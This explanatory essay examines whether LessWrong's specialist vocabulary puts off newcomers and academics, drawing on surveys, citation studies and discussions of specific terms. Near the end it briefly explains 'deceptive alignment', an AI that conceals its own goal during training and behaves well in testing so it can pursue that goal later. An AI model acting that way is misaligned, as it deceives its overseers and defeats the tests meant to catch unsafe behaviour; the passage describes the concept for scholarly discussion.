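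Bullock and colleagues' definitions were also in plain English, whereas the jargon list on LessWrong defines an "affective death spiral" as what happens when "positive attributions combine with the halo effect in a positive feedback loop". A newcomer would need to know that the halo effect is the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others. A plainer version might be "liking something more and more because each good thing you believe about it makes you readier to believe the next". The list's entry for "Beisutsukai", "a fictional secret society of Bayesians", relies on a word that the list defines in three ways. If plain definitions didn't make reading feel easier for the panel, definitions like these are unlikely to help more.

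A useful test would randomly assign first-time visitors to see a post as it is, with pop-up definitions, or rewritten in plainer language. The test needs the plain version because the American experiment suggests that replacing jargon and explaining it have different effects. A fourth group could get a personalised glossary.

The researchers would then have to follow everyone they had assigned, including people who left within seconds. Whether visitors finish the post and come back within a month would show whether jargon drives them away. To measure understanding, some visitors should also answer questions about the post or summarise its main point for the author to grade without knowing which version they had read. Asking visitors how well they think they understood would not be enough, because jargon easily impresses people.

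To be fair to the gatekeeping argument, the test should also check whether any extra comments that definitions draw from newcomers are good, and whether the people who wrote them had read the background posts. People who get a quick definition may follow fewer links, as the defender of a little intimidation feared. Judges should grade the comments without knowing which version the writer saw, and some should come from outside the community so that they don't mistake fluent jargon for a good argument.

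Such a test would need many visitors. Suppose 5 percent of newcomers normally return within a month and definitions raise this to 6 percent. The test would need about 8,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a difference in reading ease as large as the one Bullock and colleagues found would take only about 35 people per group. So it would be far easier to test whether jargon makes a LessWrong post feel harder to read than whether it makes people leave.

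## Does the vocabulary keep academics out?

Every academic discipline has specialist vocabulary, so people who say that LessWrong's puts academics off tend to mean something narrower. Some mean that members renamed ideas scholars already had. Others mean that scholars can't follow what members write, that they won't cite it, or that the words mark anyone who uses them as an outsider to academic work. Any of these complaints could be true without the others.

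### Where members think their words come from

LessWrong's terminology page lists the *LessWrong Diaspora Jargon Survey*, dated 22 March 2018, by a user called namespace. "Diaspora" refers to the blogs and chatrooms that members moved to as the old site declined. Namespace suspected that members often didn't know where their terms came from, and so wouldn't know where to look for earlier research. The 53 respondents came from namespace's friends and from six chatrooms, including namespace's own invitation-only server.

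Respondents said whether each of twelve terms came from academia, from the LessWrong diaspora or from neither. Namespace picked ten terms whose wording didn't give away their origin, plus "observer effect" and "ugh field" as easy ones for comparison. The results page, *Jargon Survey*, gives these scores:

| Term | Rough meaning | Origin, according to namespace | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
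| Observer effect | Measuring something changes it | Academia | 98.1% |
| Ugh field | A subject a person has learned to avoid thinking about | LessWrong | 94.3% |
| Epistemic learned helplessness | Refusing to be swayed by arguments one can't judge | LessWrong | 79.2% |
| Inside view/outside view | Judging a case by its details, or by how similar cases turned out | Academia | 75.5% |
| Terminal/instrumental values | Things wanted for their own sake, or as a means | Academia | 67.9% |
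| Illusion of transparency | Overestimating how clearly others see what one means | Academia | 66.0% |
| Alief | A gut-level attitude that can contradict belief | Academia | 49.1% |
| Anti-inductive | Having patterns that vanish once people notice them, as in markets | LessWrong | 39.6% |
| Motte and bailey | Arguing for a bold claim, then retreating to a modest one when challenged | Academia | 35.8% |
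| Optimiser's curse | The option with the best estimate tends to disappoint | Academia | 30.2% |
| Chinese robber fallacy | Condemning a large group with true stories about a few members | LessWrong | 22.6% |
| Map and territory | Beliefs and the reality they describe | Neither | 18.9% |

Random guessing would get a third of the answers right. Four of the five lowest scores are in the range that 53 people would usually get by guessing, so respondents showed no sign of knowing where those four terms came from.

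Respondents made mistakes in both directions, so they were not consistently claiming scholars' ideas for their own community. Excluding the two easy terms and "map and territory", an average of 37 percent credited an academic term to the community, and 38 percent credited a community term to academia.

Some of the official answers are also debatable. Namespace disregarded the result for "map and territory" because its source, Alfred Korzybski, could count as an academic or not. In the comments, the person who coined "ugh field" said it came from conversations with friends at the University of California, Santa Barbara, between 2001 and 2003. Two of those friends took it to the Singularity Institute around 2008, and a LessWrong post followed in 2010. If so, the best answer was arguably "neither", which only three respondents chose.

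A sample this small can show that some active members were wrong about where their words came from, but not how common this was, because the respondents were volunteers from a few chatrooms and most of the terms were deliberately hard. It also doesn't show that members rename things, since all seven academic terms kept their academic names. One commenter pointed out that anyone who searches for "alief" therefore soon reaches the philosophy papers. Namespace replied that "alief" was an easy case and that the source of "terminal" and "instrumental" values had been hard to find.

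Commenters disagreed about whether not knowing where a term came from does any harm. One said that most mathematicians couldn't say who came up with the concepts they use, and that mathematics had not suffered much. Others answered that a reader who doesn't know the source can't check whether someone has since distorted the idea, or tell what dispute it belonged to. The comparison with mathematics is weaker for philosophical terms, because a mathematician can check a theorem by proving it again, but nobody can work out from the phrase "motte and bailey" that the philosopher Nicholas Shackel devised it to criticise postmodernist writers.

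### Is "steelmanning" a new name for charity?

Comparing particular words gives better evidence of renaming. In one LessWrong discussion, a critic argued that much of the site's vocabulary had mainstream equivalents and was therefore an unnecessary barrier. Another member offered "steelmanning" as a counterexample, arguing that although philosophers already had the "principle of charity", that term began in the philosophy of language and people now use it elsewhere with a different meaning, so a new word avoids confusion. The critic replied that analytic philosophers were much less confused than this suggested, and that existing confusion was a poor reason to add more.

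In the philosophy of language, the principle of charity is a principle for working out what someone's words mean. An interpreter of an unknown language has to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly sensible, because otherwise there would be no way to match the words to things in the world. Courses on argument teach a simpler version, which is to choose the more reasonable reading when a passage could mean two things.

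Suppose someone writes that self-driving cars should be illegal because they kill people. Ordinary cars kill people too, so the argument looks weak. A charitable reader might take the writer to mean that self-driving cars kill more people per mile than human drivers do, and would check whether the rest of the text fits. A steelman can be an argument the writer never made, and possibly a better one, such as that one faulty software update could make every car fail on the same day.

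A steelman differs from a charitable reading because it only has to be strong, not faithful to what the person meant. But when a member uses "steelman" to mean only a fair reading, "charitable reading" would do just as well, and philosophers would recognise it.

The same defender of new words mentioned a clearer case of renaming, CFAR's "TAP" (trigger-action plan), such as "when I sit down at my desk, I will open the report". Psychologists call this an "implementation intention". The defender argued that the short name is easier to use in practice, and that academics are themselves bad at reusing other groups' terms. Both points may be right, but someone who searches for "TAP" will mostly find workshop material and miss the psychologists' experiments. Adding the academic name to the wiki page would solve this. Namespace wanted to do much the same with an online jargon dictionary that would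 have served as a "Rosetta stone" between the two vocabularies.

Writers outside the community have noticed the habit too. In the 2024 essay *Rat Traps*, Sheon Han uses the word "columbusing" for rediscovering what academics already know. Han finds the charge tempting but thinks the best of these bloggers were good at passing knowledge on. Han's more serious complaint is that these bloggers now draw on a small set of favourite books and on each other's blogs. That would cut them off from scholarship even if they used every academic term correctly.

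### Do papers with more jargon get fewer citations?

In *Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) examined 21,486 articles on cave research, a field that draws on several disciplines whose members often disagree about terms. Articles with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract tended to receive fewer citations. Martínez and Mammola advise scientists to keep jargon to the parts of a paper where they can't avoid it, because the title and abstract attract readers.

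Maximilian Noichl then tried something similar on 64,813 philosophy articles published since 2000. Noichl explains in *Jargon for Trouble*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, that the cave researchers had taken their jargon list from glossaries, but philosophy was too varied for a single list. Noichl used the rarity of words in general English instead. Each word's score is the base-ten logarithm of its frequency per million words, plus 3. "Muffin" appears about ten times in a million words and scores 4, while "basically" appears a hundred times and scores 5. A title's score is the average for its words, excluding very common ones such as "the".

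Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so Noichl compared each paper's count with the number expected for its age. Papers with simpler titles did better. For a ten-year-old paper, the difference was about 0.92 citations, or roughly 14 percent of the 6.45 that the average paper of that age had.

Noichl gives two possible explanations and thinks the data can't distinguish between them. Hard words in a title may put readers off, or they may be a sign of a specialised paper, which few people would need to cite however it was worded. A reader suggested a third explanation, that authors use jargon to disguise weak papers. Noichl found that papers in 20 highly regarded journals had slightly rarer words in their titles than papers elsewhere, which counts against that idea.

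Another reader objected that philosophers' most troublesome jargon is common words used in special senses, such as "free" and "valid". Noichl's method misses these words, so it would also miss much of LessWrong's jargon. It would count "corrigibility" as jargon but not "update", "taboo" or "inner alignment".

Neither study covers alignment research, and both compare academic papers with other academic papers. They give alignment researchers a reason to write plainer titles and abstracts, but they don't show whether academics would cite a LessWrong post rewritten in ordinary English.

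### Posts, papers and the people who read them

Many academics would not come across the post in the first place. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, leaves out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and preprints (papers shared before peer review), and acknowledges that this excludes a significant part of the field. The exclusion is based on where work appeared, so even a clear post would have been left out.

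Academics sometimes cite the forums. The philosophy paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) lists in its references a LessWrong post that offers a quick-start guide to AI safety and neighbouring communities. One citation can't show how common this is, but it shows that a post in the right form can be useful to scholars.

The academics in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* give several reasons for the distance between the two groups, and none of them is vocabulary. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Researchers also disagree with claims whose wording they understand. Krueger has written that some claims common on LessWrong,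 such as that AIs will be "rational agents", make established researchers think its members are overconfident beginners.

In 2023 Krueger reported three reasons why researchers on the other side don't write papers: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to write them. Publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI.

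Not knowing how to write a machine-learning paper comes closest to a language problem, but replacing the jargon would not fix it. A reviewer expects experiments, comparisons with existing methods and an account of earlier work. Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works inside, overlook earlier work. They say these newcomers don't engage with mainstream venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Reinventing a method is worse than renaming an idea, because people spend months on work that someone has already done.

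Academic interest has also grown even though the vocabulary has not been simplified. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Transformer attributes the growing interest to powerful AI becoming a mainstream idea. Interest among students doesn't show that established professors are interested too, and jargon may still have slowed some people down, but it can't have been much of a barrier for those who applied to MATS.

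### The study of AI safety's culture

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, First Monday, 2024) examines how people who worry about AI risk maintain a community of their own. It analyses the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study threats to human survival, have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

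Vocabulary is not one of the four parts, so the study is only indirect evidence about jargon. It is also more about how the community draws people in than how it keeps them out. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models and only later realises how much the community has shaped these choices. Ahmed and colleagues worry that the community's members and ideas have spread through universities, companies and policy organisations, and want outsiders to understand its culture so they can evaluate its claims.

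Ahmed gave more detail in Justin Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). Some computer science professors had accepted money from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried to free them from teaching. According to Ahmed, they treated it as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. Ahmed and some colleagues had also seen forum users suggest leaving out or playing down a project's links to effective altruism. If those users were right that the association hurts credibility, words that reveal it could do the same. The interview's best support for the idea that jargon marks people as outsiders is therefore indirect.

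The way the journal issue was put together calls for some caution. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers on power in AI that were struggling to get published, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Some earlier reviewers had found the papers too negative or too general about the people they described. The editors thought those reviewers were protecting the field from criticism, which is possible. But critics who share a point of view are less demanding reviewers of each other's generalisations, and these critics also faulted AI safety for insularity.

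The study has nonetheless found readers. *What Is AI Safety?* cites it, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* takes up its account of the field. But academic prose can evidently put off forum readers too. On LessWrong, the few replies to a copy of the abstract and introduction were about the writing. One reader found the large blocks of text hard to get through and couldn't find the main point. That reader's comment used "AFAICT", an abbreviation from the site's own jargon list. The person who shared the text explained that it wasn't their paper.

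Another guest on the podcast, Émile Torres, did object to particular words. Torres spent ten years in the movement and is now one of its harshest critics. Torres says many of its writers use "humanity" to include any descendants of our species, even if they are no longer biologically human. Someone who promises to prevent "human extinction" in this sense could accept the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* if suitable successors replaced it. Torres calls this a trick. It needn't be deliberate, since philosophers often broaden the meaning of a familiar word and publish their definition, but a policymaker who hears only the slogan will probably misunderstand it. Malcolm Ocean's argument for strange-sounding names applies well here.

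Han's essay comes closer to the complaint about outsiders. Han treats "Bayesian" as a watchword that helps identify a member of the community, and warns that people resist being persuaded by those who don't speak their dialect. But Han also observes that "updating", "inferential distance" and "ugh field" have spread through Silicon Valley. Wider use makes these words a less reliable sign of who belongs to LessWrong.

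### What happens when scholars adopt the terms

Several of the terms have appeared in academic writing, though not always with the same meaning. Their use there suggests that the words themselves don't keep academics away.

The 2019 paper that named mesa-optimizers also described *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned system has its own goal and understands that its trainers would change that goal if they noticed it, so it behaves as they want during training in order to pursue the goal later. Navaie, who works at Lancaster University, uses the term as standard vocabulary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Navaie warns that a model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing, so even a pass could be a sign of deceptive alignment.

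This is close to the original idea but looser. The emphasis has moved from training to testing, and the system no longer has to be a mesa-optimizer. Navaie also lists the 2019 paper among the evidence that AI systems may deceive, although the paper made a theoretical argument and didn't report a system that had deceived anyone. Askell warned that a name can make an idea seem more solid than it is, and her warning applies here, even though later experiments have provided evidence of deception.

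The term's route into academic writing helps separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of venue. The 2019 work appeared as both a series of Alignment Forum posts and a paper, with the same jargon in each, and Navaie cites the paper. "Context disaster" stayed on Arbital, and Navaie calls a closely related problem "goal mis-generalization", citing machine-learning papers. Two terms are too few to settle the matter, and the 2019 work may have succeeded because its argument was more fully developed. Still, unfamiliar words did not stop an academic from using an idea published in a form academics normally cite.

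Other terms have changed less. Navaie proposes a code of conduct for safety research that includes an "infohazard adjudication procedure", a way to decide which findings are too dangerous to publish in full. "Infohazard" is short for "information hazard", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a risk that comes from spreading true information. The short form is common on LessWrong, and the forums helped to spread Bostrom's term instead of replacing it. Navaie uses it in Bostrom's sense.

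"Corrigibility" has moved further from its original meaning. The 2026 conference paper *Corrigibility Transformation* keeps the word but drops the 2015 condition about broken safety measures, which leaves a narrower idea that is easier to express mathematically.

The word "alignment" has spread to many people who have no connection with the forums. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites a 2024 study of alignment in models that handle both pictures and text. In that study, the word means training a model on examples of better and worse answers, partly so that it invents fewer details about a picture. Navaie reserves the word for keeping highly capable systems compatible with human values even in the worst case. An academic who searches for "alignment" will find plenty of work on both and will have to read each paper to learn which problem it addresses.

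Politicians have also picked up some of the vocabulary. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his forums on AI, asked everyone in the room for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe caused by AI. The term is easy to grasp, but "doom" can mean human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, so two people could give the same number and be worried about different things.
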